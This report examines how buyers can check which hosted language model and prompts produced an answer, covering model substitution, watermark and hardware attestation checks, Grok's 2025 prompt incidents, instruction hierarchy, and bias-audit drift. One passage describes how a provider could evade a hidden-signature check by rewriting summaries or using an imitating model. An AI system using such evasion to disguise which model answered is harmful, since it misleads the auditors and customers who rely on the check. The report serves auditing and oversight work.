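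With open models, the choice is now often which company runs the model. In 2026, Mei and colleagues reached 37 endpoints for two models through OpenRouter, a gateway that discloses where it sends requests. Several ran heavily compressed weights, six ignored the requested temperature, and at least one added its own system prompt. A buyer can restrict OpenRouter to one company, but a vendor who leaves the choice to the gateway may get a noticeably different version of the same model from one request to the next, even if no one breaks a promise.

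### What the hospital could test

The hospital's staff can't see the records vendor's page of instructions or set the temperature, which rules out most of the tests:

| Test | What the tester needs | What the hospital has |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | A place to type a question | A button that summarises charts |
| Standard exam | Published scores for the same setup | No published scores for this product |
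| Classifier | Sample answers from each candidate model to the same full prompt | Only its own part of the prompt |
| Token probabilities | Numbers from the API | Finished text |
| Two-sample test | Trusted answers to the same full prompt, with the same settings | Its own earlier summaries |

If the hospital rented the model directly and compared its summaries with those from the button, it would mostly be measuring the effect of the vendor's instructions. Mei and colleagues designed their test to tolerate honest differences, but it still flagged an endpoint that added its own system prompt. It did so in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although nobody had shown that the endpoint served the wrong model.

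Gao and colleagues suggest a more useful comparison, between an API and the same API at an earlier date. The hospital could write 50 fictional charts and, on Monday, click the button five times for each. That gives 250 summaries, about as many answers as Gao and colleagues used. On Thursday it would do the same again. The provider had replaced the model for every request, so q is 1 and a sample of this size has a reasonable chance of showing the change. (If the vendor's settings leave no randomness, five clicks will produce nearly the same summary five times, and the hospital should write more charts instead.)

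If the two batches clearly differed, the hospital would learn that something had changed since Monday, but not whether the provider had replaced the model, the vendor had raised its relevance threshold, or the host had altered a setting. The hospital also has to collect the first batch before anything goes wrong. Even with both batches, it could not prove which model wrote a particular patient's summary on Thursday, especially if the host sends requests to more than one model.

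For patient safety, counting missed drug reactions is probably still more useful than testing which model is running. The hospital needs to know the model's identity mainly to judge whether the provider's safety tests still apply. The records vendor can identify the model more easily because it controls the full prompt and some of the settings and can query the host directly.

### Proof from the seller's side

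A seller can also help buyers check its claims. Some services show a short summary of a model's reasoning next to the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a signature in that summary. A trusted auditor uses a secret key to select about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. An ordinary summary of 100 tokens might contain 30 of them, give or take five. If a summary of that length contains 50, the marked model almost certainly wrote it.

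With the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine summaries, the test caught on average between 97.5% and 100% of substituted ones, depending on the subject. Because the test judges each summary separately, an auditor can detect a small diversion without an enormous sample. If a substitute model wrote 10 of 100 summaries, the auditor would expect to reject about 11, compared with one if the seller were honest. This estimate assumes the method works as well on large commercial models as on those in the main tests, which had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

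A seller can still evade the test. Rewriting the summaries bilingually cut the average detection rate to 79%, and in the worst case a substitute trained to imitate marked summaries passed the test 63% of the time. A seller could also have the advertised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer, because the signature covers only the summary.

Secure hardware can also let a buyer check which model produced an answer. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that protects the software and data inside it from the machine's operator. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software loaded there, which can include the model's weights, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one for the advertised model. This process, called attestation, requires the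 buyer to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller.

This protection seems to slow a model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use than a single request, output fell by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%. A large model spread over many chips might slow down more.

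Getting sellers to adopt it is probably harder, because they need suitable chips, software that outsiders can inspect, and a trustworthy way to publish the fingerprints. With a closed model, a matching fingerprint can show that the seller is running the same file as last week, but outsiders still can't examine the file.

If the host had attested every summary and the records vendor had passed the attestations on, the hospital would have seen the fingerprint change on Wednesday. It would have known that the model was different, but not that the new one followed length limits more strictly. Attestation of the model also would not show which passages the vendor's software had left out of the request, or what the vendor's instructions said. The fingerprint would stay the same even if somebody rewrote those instructions.

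## Grok's altered instructions and prompts written by several companies

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had two embarrassing incidents with its chatbot, Grok. xAI attributed both to changes in the instructions Grok receives before users' questions, not to the model itself. Fingerprinting the model would probably not have revealed either problem.

Grok replies to people who tag it on X, the social network that xAI owns. On 14 May it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. A user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got a discussion of violence against white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes how Grok apologised when users objected, then immediately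 returned to the subject.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", and whoever made it had got round the company's review process. xAI did not name the person, publish the wording or state how long the altered prompt was in use. Platformer reported that the replies stopped within a few hours, while Newsday reported only that they appeared to have stopped by the next day. xAI restored the old prompt and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change.

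Grok went wrong again eight weeks later, when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Anyone who had read the published prompt could easily identify that line as a likely cause, and xAI removed it on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

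But in its full explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, xAI blamed different instructions. xAI said an update to code "upstream" of the bot had brought discarded instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They ran for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline. NDTV quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

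xAI's engineers found the responsible lines by ablation, which means removing part of a system and running it again to see what changes. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The last two could come from any company's style guide. In a thread full of hatred, though, they led Grok to match the hatred. xAI did not publish how much each line contributed, or whether the "politically incorrect" line in the public prompt had made things worse.

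The remark about the underlying model is only partly fair. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models first train on unfiltered text from the internet, and he thought the changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it. Another model given the same three lines might only have sounded chatty. If xAI had tested the model's safety in June with the usual prompt, the results could have been accurate without predicting how Grok would behave on 8 July.

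Publishing the prompts did not help much either. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people was missing from the published history (Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he suggested automating this. Earlier, in February, xAI had removed an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism, blaming an employee for it, but in April Grok was still avoiding that criticism. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when asked for more openness about such controls.

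Still, xAI was able to explain the July failure within four days because it had trained the model and written the instructions, and it owned both the code that assembled them and the network where the replies appeared. Its engineers could delete any line and try again. In the hospital's chain, different companies hold those powers.

### How the prompts are combined

A chat model's input starts as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. Software joins the messages into one text, with markers between them, and the model reads all of it. During training, the model learns to give some roles priority over others, a ranking researchers call an instruction hierarchy. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, distinguish this from ordinary instruction-following because it concerns which instruction the model should follow when two conflict.

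OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sets out one such ranking. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then any system messages that OpenAI adds, then the developer's messages, then the user's. Quoted text and tool results, such as those from a web search, have no authority of their own. The spec's "developer" is any customer of OpenAI's API, so in the hospital's case it would be a vendor.

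The hospital has no rank in this scheme. If the records vendor's software puts the hospital's two sentences in the same message as its own page of instructions, both texts have a developer's authority. OpenAI's general rule is that the later of two instructions with equal authority prevails. The detailed version of the rule refers to later messages, however, so it is unclear which instruction prevails when both are in the same message. The ranking is an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully follow it.

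Most companies keep their part of the text secret. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) lists the usual reasons: protecting commercial information, making it harder for attackers to extract or override the instructions, and preserving safety rules. For a vendor that rents its model, the prompt may also be much of what distinguishes its product from a competitor's. OpenAI warns developers that they may not know what its system messages contain, or even that there are any. In the University of California, San Francisco's list of what OpenAI publishes, *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, the main entry under system instructions is the Model Spec. The Model Spec gives the general rules, but not the text that accompanied a particular request.

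### Moving the same fact from one prompt to another

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if information appears in the system prompt or the user's message. They used a large and a small model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist", "Christian" and "union leader". Each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for a reader from each group. In one version the system prompt identified the reader, and in another the reader's own message did.

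A separate program scored how negative each text was, from 0 to 1. For each group described, the team subtracted the lowest score for any reader from the highest. Suppose a text about centrists scores 0.7 when the reader is a socialist, 0.1 when the reader is a centrist, and somewhere in between for everyone else. The range is 0.6. If the range is only 0.2 when readers identify themselves, moving that fact into the system prompt has widened it by 0.4. Averaged over all 50 groups, the real differences were:

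| Company | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

For example, when the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the large Anthropic model, wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When the reader's own message gave the same information, the model wrote that centrists draw ideas from both left and right.

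The team also asked the models to rank four cases in each of 40 scenarios, such as patients waiting for an organ, where the user's identity had no bearing on who should come first. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. When the user's message identified the user as Black, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D. When the system prompt did so instead, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and wrote its reasons in an imitation of Black American speech. Four patients make six pairs, and the two orders agree on five of them, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Across the scenarios, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given with no identity than stating it in the user's message did, except with the small Anthropic model.

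These results can't be attributed to position alone, because the wording changed too. The user's message contained only "I am" and the identity, while the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which sounds like a request to take sides. The experiment shows that a sentence the user never sees can turn a neutral description into a hostile one, but not how much of that change came from the sentence's position.

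Neumann and colleagues argue that an organisation that notices a bias cannot tell whether it comes from its own prompt, from one another company added, or from the combination. They did not test this, since they varied only the prompts a customer can write, but it follows from which prompts each organisation can see. Their claim that each organisation sees only its own contribution is a little too strong, since the records vendor can read the hospital's two sentences. But neither the vendor nor the hospital can read anything the model provider adds afterwards.

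### When the instructions conflict

In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava kept the wording of the instructions fixed and changed only how they reached the model. In a typical test, up to five parties each asked for a different capitalization style in the same piece of data, so a reply could satisfy only one of them. The researchers collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 downloadable models, most of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

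One of their tests closely resembles the case of a vendor and its customer, because it put instructions from two parties in the same system message. Models followed the second instruction between 11% and 36% of the time, counting only replies that followed one of the two. OpenAI's two downloadable models followed it 29% and 33% of the time, although the company's general rule favours later instructions. If a vendor pastes a customer's text below its own, the model will probably follow the vendor's text in most direct contradictions.

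The results were different when the instructions were in separate messages. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later messages, every model from Alibaba's Qwen family followed the policy less than half the time, while the two OpenAI models followed it 63% and 76% of the time. A vendor that switched from one family to the other could therefore change whose instructions prevail without editing the prompts.

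The employee reading the output would rarely find out about the conflict. At most 2.92% of replies to a two-way conflict mentioned it or hedged, based on a search for typical phrases. The test used one-line contradictions in made-up tasks, and the hosted models that most vendors rent may behave better. But the test was easy in one way, because the contradictions were blunt and a model could have pointed them out.

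*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each instruction a priority number, so that any number of companies could be ranked. Laddha and colleagues tested a version of this. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, the largest Qwen model followed the one with higher priority 95% of the time with reasoning switched on, and 76% without it. When the team also counted replies that followed neither instruction, no model reached 95%, even with only two ranks. Someone would also have to decide whether the vendor or the hospital gets the higher number. And a ranking only helps when instructions contradict each other, and those in the pneumonia case did not.

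### Two prompts that do little harm apart

Suppose an employer buys a tool that rejects some job applications before a person reads them. The vendor's prompt tells the model to treat any requirement that an application doesn't mention as unmet. The employer's prompt adds a list of requirements, including a driving licence and willingness to work weekends, and tells the model to reject anyone who fails one. An engineer runs the same 1,000 applications through four versions of the tool (the numbers are invented):

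| Prompts in use | Applications rejected |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Vendor's only | 12% |
| Employer's only | 13% |
| Both | 40% |

The employer's list sets requirements that an application can fail to mention, such as a driving licence, and the vendor's line stops the model from giving applicants the benefit of the doubt. Together, they cause the tool to reject hundreds of people, many of whom can drive but didn't think to say so.

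If the two effects merely added up, the tool would reject 10 + 2 + 3 = 15% of applications. The remaining 25 points are the interaction, the part that appears only when both prompts are present:

interaction = 40 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 25

That is five-sixths of the 30-point rise, and testing either prompt alone would miss it. If the vendor tests its prompt before any customer has added to it, it correctly measures a rise in rejections from 10% to 12% and reasonably concludes that the prompt does little. If the employer blanks out its own text, it correctly measures a fall from 40% to 12% and may conclude that its list caused nearly all of the rise.

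Ablation on the full system has the opposite fault of overstating the prompts' combined effect. Removing the vendor's prompt lowers the rate by 27 points and removing the employer's lowers it by 28, which adds up to 55 points when there are only 30 to explain. xAI's engineers could have had the same problem with their three lines, but they didn't need to divide the result among companies.

A common way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing what a group achieves together. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one changes on arrival. With two prompts there are two orders:

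| Order | Vendor's prompt adds | Employer's prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's first | 12 − 10 = 2 | 40 − 12 = 28 |
| Employer's first | 40 − 13 = 27 | 13 − 10 = 3 |
| Average | 14.5 | 15.5 |

The averages add up to 30. Each prompt gets its own small effect plus 12.5 points, which is half of the interaction. The interaction is split equally because Shapley's rules treat the two orders alike, not because of anything the engineer observed. Someone could object that the vendor's prompt was always there first and the employer chose to add to it. On that view, only the top row counts, and the employer's share is 28.

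The split measures causal contribution under a convention, not blame. If the vendor's manual had warned customers not to list requirements that people seldom put in applications, and the employer had ignored it, most people would blame the employer. If the employer had instead asked how the tool treats missing information and the vendor had refused to answer, most would blame the vendor. The shares are 14.5 and 15.5 in both cases. People may mean three things by asking who made the decision, and the Shapley value bears only on whose part changed the output. It also doesn't show whether the extra rejections were wrong, which depends on the applicants.

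### Who could run the test

The calculation requires all four rejection rates, so whoever does it must be able to include or remove each prompt independently. The employer can get only two of the four because it can't switch off the vendor's instructions. The vendor can get all four because the employer's text passes through its software, though it may need permission to reuse the job applications. Each additional prompt doubles the number of combinations to test. If the model provider adds its own system message, there are eight, and four of them require removing text that neither the vendor nor the employer controls.

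Reading both prompts would be a poor substitute for testing their effect. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about whether system prompts reliably do what their authors intend. They warn that officials who inspect the wording without testing its effect may get a "false sense of control". In the screening example, a careful reader might guess that the two prompts would combine badly, but would be unlikely to predict the 40% figure.

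An interaction this large is easy to detect. Even with a separate random sample of 100 applications for each version, the estimate of 25 points would typically be off by about seven points, and running the same applications through all four versions would usually reduce the error. The vendor could run the four versions with the employer's text and share the rejection rates without revealing its own prompt. The employer would then have to trust the vendor's figures or pay an auditor to check them. Testing a past incident would also require a record of the prompts used at the time and access to the old model.

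## A bias audit repeated after a year

An engineer can test how a screening tool behaved last year only if the model it used is still available, and commercial models often disappear within a year or two. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four commercial models for bias in September 2025 and tried to repeat the test a year later. Two providers had retired their models, an inference host had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used, and the fourth gave different results under the same model identifier.

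Some laws treat a bias audit as valid for a fixed time. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, lets an employer rely on an audit of its hiring software for a year.

### How the audit worked

Facchini studied investment decisions, not hiring. Facchini instructed each model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, read a short description of a start-up with an AI language-learning tool, and decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name and university changed. Each of the 36 names suggested a man or a woman from one of six backgrounds. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

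Combining 36 names with six universities gave 216 possible founders. Facchini submitted each one 25 times because a model's answers vary, so one audit of one model took 5,400 calls. The audits of September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 took 248,400 calls in all, most of them in October, when each model also assessed five other start-ups.

The models favoured founders from elite universities. Facchini asked whether a measurement of this premium would still be accurate a year later. Facchini does not argue that the premium is unfair, since investors may have good reasons to value a degree from Oxford.

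### The model that kept its name

The surviving model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. In September 2025 it gave elite founders €16,950 more than others on average, and a year later €12,966 more. Some models give much larger or more varied amounts than others, so Facchini also calculated Cohen's d, which is each gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts spread. In 2025 the standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 16,950/36,000, or 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

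| Effect on the amount (Cohen's d) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latino name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
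| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Some of these changes could be chance, and the October run helps to show which, because it came only five weeks after the September one. The premium for women rose from 0.18 to 0.22 over the year but was back at 0.18 five weeks later, so the rise was probably chance. The premium for elite universities fell by 0.10 over the year and then moved by only 0.01 in five weeks, so that fall looks more like a real change.

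The statistical tests are less clear than the table. Taken together, the nine effects changed more than chance would easily explain. If nothing had changed, differences this large would turn up in about one in 200 comparisons (p = 0.005). But Facchini could not firmly establish a change in any single effect. Nine independent comparisons have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck at the usual 5% level, so Facchini used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons.

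The 5,400 calls provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each name appears in 150 of them. If a model favors the name Marie Martin, that bias may recur in all 150 calls. The fall in the elite premium is statistically significant when every call is treated as independent (corrected p = 0.029), but not in a stricter analysis that allows for the repeated names (corrected p = 0.585).

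One repeat per model is not enough to show how much results vary from day to day. Over the same five weeks, the elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that passed the strict test (corrected p = 0.009). The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but this change did not pass the strict test. Both models' results therefore shifted more in five weeks than gpt-4.1's did in a year. Facchini cannot tell whether Claude's rise was a lasting change or ordinary variation, and either would be a problem for someone relying on the audit. A lasting change would mean that September's result was out of date by October, while ordinary variation would mean that the single September run did not measure the premium very precisely.

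Facchini's prompt files from the two years are identical, so a change of wording can't explain the results. But the program did not save the name of the model that answered in 2025, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The program's code is the only evidence that the answers came from gpt-4.1.

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the model behind the identifier stays the same but the provider serves it differently, perhaps with a new safety filter or different default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. The Wednesday update that caused the hospital's summary to omit the rash was product drift, because the provider put a new fine-tune behind an old name.

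Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again three months later. According to Facchini, the models' answers to maths problems, programming tasks and sensitive questions changed a great deal between the two tests. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models.

A more recent case is Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, Google announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash, so an audit done on release day would have described the model behind that name for eight weeks. Software that requested the old model kept working, and its users had no particular reason to notice the change. In Facchini's tests, the elite premium rose from 0.41 in the old version to 0.61 in the new one, and the premium for women rose from 0.25 to 0.47.

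Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from gpt-4.1's answers which kind of drift occurred. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model, but Facchini found no document showing that such a change happened between the audits.

When a provider retires a model, requests for it normally fail, so the vendor at least has to notice. It must then choose a replacement that nobody has audited. Facchini compared each original with its successor:

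| Original and successor | Elite premium (Cohen's d) | Average gap in euros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37, 0.34 | 12,966, 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42, 0.41 | 32,141, 21,051 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24, 0.77 | 31,421, 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23, 0.51 | 24,084, 19,691 |

The change in a premium often depends on whether it is measured in euros or in Cohen's d. OpenAI's premium nearly doubled in euros but fell slightly in Cohen's d, because the new model's amounts are more spread out. Mistral's fell in euros but rose in Cohen's d. When Facchini tested all nine effects together, every successor differed from its original, but only the changes in DeepSeek's premiums for elite universities and for women remained significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same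 day but the other pairs a year apart, so version drift may account for part of the differences in those pairs.

DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much money founders received toward whether they were funded at all. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who looked only at the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

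### The theory of evidence anchoring

Facchini uses these results to develop a theory called evidence anchoring. How long an audit stays useful depends on whether the bias belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who decides when the model changes. An organisation that runs its own downloaded copy controls the changes, so an ordinary audit works. Facchini is concerned with biases that many models share, probably because they learned from similar data, in models that a provider controls. The theory has four propositions about this case:

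1. The bias persists when the provider changes the model.
2. The audit result expires anyway, because it describes one particular model.
3. Neither the organisation nor the regulator can tell from the audit or the model's answers when it has expired, and nothing obliges the provider to announce it.
4. An organisation that relies on the audit is therefore explaining a model it doesn't control, using evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

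Facchini developed the theory after collecting the data from the first two audits, so those audits can only show that the theory fits their results. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs with the language-learning start-up and in 35 of the 36 combinations of six models and six start-ups, which supports the first proposition. But Facchini chose elite education partly because the study needed a bias that every model had, so its persistence is not very surprising. The effects of ethnic background, which Local Law 144 does cover, were less steady. For gpt-4.1, a small premium for Han Chinese names became a small penalty, but each background had only six names, and leaving one out can reverse an effect that small.

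An old audit is still useful for some purposes if the direction of a bias stays the same. A fund that learned in 2025 that models favour Oxford graduates could have kept guarding against that bias in 2026, whichever model it used. But the size of the bias also matters. The old DeepSeek model funded about 55.5% of non-elite founders and 62.3% of elite ones, a ratio of 0.89. Its successor funded about 57% and 91%, a ratio of 0.63. If these were two groups of job applicants, an employer might accept the first ratio but would have good reason to worry about the second.

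The second proposition depends on how large a change should make an audit expire. Facchini's additional tests ruled out a change of 0.20 or more in gpt-4.1's elite premium, so a regulator who cared only about changes of that size could reasonably have kept using the 2025 figure. Facchini sets no tolerance, but in practice an audit needs one, because otherwise even a trivial change would invalidate it.

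It is harder to know how far the results apply to other tasks. Even for investment, the size of the premium depended on the start-up. For five of the six models, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest, though the start-ups always came in the same order, so some of this difference may come from changes during the run. Hiring software adds CVs, a job description and a vendor's instructions, and its results could be either more stable or less. Facchini also cites 2025 research that tested an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managers' decisions and found their answers largely consistent. An employer therefore can't use this study to estimate how much its own tool has changed, but it has no good reason to assume that the tool hasn't changed.

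### How much notice providers give

On 29 October 2026 Facchini examined the public policies and contracts of six companies. Five of them served the models in the study:

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a generally available model | Notice given in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
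| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI allows itself to give less than six months' notice if safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026 it announced that gpt-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, and according to Facchini it gave no reason for the shorter notice. Mistral announced its model's retirement on 27 February and retired it on 31 May. The case against Mistral is slightly weaker, because Facchini read its policy eight months after the announcement and the promise of six months' notice may have been added in between.

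Facchini found no contract that promised a stable model or notice of changes, though large customers may negotiate better terms. Anthropic states its 60-day notice period in its documentation, which it can edit, but not in its commercial terms.

Notice of a model's retirement may also reach only the next company in the chain. OpenAI emails customers who are using the model, which would include a vendor that rents it directly but not the employer that bought the vendor's screening tool. If the vendor rents the model through a cloud platform, the retirement date can differ. In June 2026 Microsoft listed gpt-4.1 for retirement from its Azure service on 14 October, three months before OpenAI's date. Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions running until October 2027, whereas OpenAI shuts them down with their base model.

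Facchini points out that none of the stated notice periods lasts a year. Some companies, however, also set a minimum lifetime for their models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each new model, usually a year after its release. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a policy of keeping models for at least 12 months after launch, according to its *Model lifecycle*. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS instead gives an earliest end date where one applies, and either six months' or 45 days' notice. Such dates help most if the first audit takes place soon after launch. They keep a model available but don't guarantee that it will behave the same way.

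### Whether a fixed version solves the problem

Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* advises customers who want control to request a specific version of a model instead of a general name such as mistral-medium-latest. However, Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash, which was a specific version, and Facchini's results for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 changed even though that identifier included a date.

In 2025 Anthropic told developers that versions with the same date "do not change". In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic still promises not to update the weights behind an identifier, but it warns that changes to the router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour. Nobody has shown that such a change caused Claude's jump from 0.71 to 0.88, which would be hard to call minor.

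A provider can also withdraw the settings that an auditor used. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 for models that accepted it. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the 21 October version of its API, so a later auditor may be unable to reproduce a test exactly.

An auditor has more control over a downloaded model. The weights of DeepSeek V3.1 are public, so someone could still repeat that audit on their own machines, although different host settings might affect the result.

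### A year under Local Law 144

Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps an employer choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The employer may use the tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

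An independent auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity category, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get that group's impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

Suppose an employer had its tool audited on 14 September 2025, when the tool used Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google shut that model down on 1 June 2026, so the vendor had to switch to another. The employer could apparently have kept relying on the audit of the old model for another three and a half months, until the audit was a year old. According to NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers must publish the date of the audit and the date they began using the tool, but the required summary does not include the model's name or the date the model changed.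 The guidance also leaves open whether a tool is still the same tool after its model changes.

Even a new audit can mislead, because auditors normally use records of past applicants. For example, a tool might select 40% of men all year, but 38% of women before the vendor changes the model halfway through and 28% afterwards. If equal numbers apply in each half, the tool selects 33% of women over the year, an impact ratio of 0.825, although the ratio is 0.95 for the first model and 0.70 for the second. After publishing the 0.825 figure, the employer can use the second model for another year.

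An employer using a tool for the first time can also rely on an audit based on other employers' records. Those employers' prompts may be quite different from its own. In the invented screening tool, the vendor's and employer's prompts together raised rejections from 10% to 40%.

The department holds the employer, not the vendor, responsible for ensuring that the audit took place, even though the vendor is more likely to know when the model changes.

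Facchini recommends tying new audits to model changes instead of the calendar. This makes sense for a change like Google's redirection of Gemini, but a company that ships several versions a day, as Cursor did, would never finish auditing. Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models. That would reveal a shared preference for elite universities, but it would not have predicted that DeepSeek's premium would triple. A vendor could instead run a small, cheap test every day and pay for a full audit when the results change by more than an agreed amount.

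### What a guarantee has to name

Like a bias audit, an alignment guarantee can expire. To stay checkable, it would have to specify the exact model version, including any fine-tune, since further training can weaken a base model's safety. It would also need to include the full prompt and the settings. Facchini ran Claude at low reasoning effort, for example, and the premium might differ if the model reasoned for longer. The guarantee would need a date too, because results can change even when the version, prompt and settings stay the same, as Claude's did.

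A checkable claim for that audit would be that claude-fable-5-1 had an elite premium of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.77) on 14 September 2026, when run with Facchini's published prompt, no system prompt and low reasoning effort. Someone who repeated the test five weeks later and got 0.88 could rule out a change of prompt or settings on their own side, but would need more runs to tell whether the model's behaviour had shifted or usually varies that much.

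They would also need access to the model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models but acknowledges that researchers lose access to those models, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Once gpt-4.1 shuts down in January, few outsiders will be able to check Facchini's figures for that model.

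## Claude's misrouted requests in 2025 and how AI incidents are traced

Facchini couldn't tell why Claude's results shifted over five weeks in 2026. Anthropic's customers had a similar puzzle in August 2025, when some complained that Claude had got worse while others saw nothing wrong. That time the company published an explanation, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which attributes the problems to three separate faults in the systems that run its models. None of the faults involved a new model or prompt, so a customer who checked the model identifier would have found the same name as before.

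### Three faults at once

The first fault was a routing error that began on 5 August, when Anthropic started sending some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers it was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens of text. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

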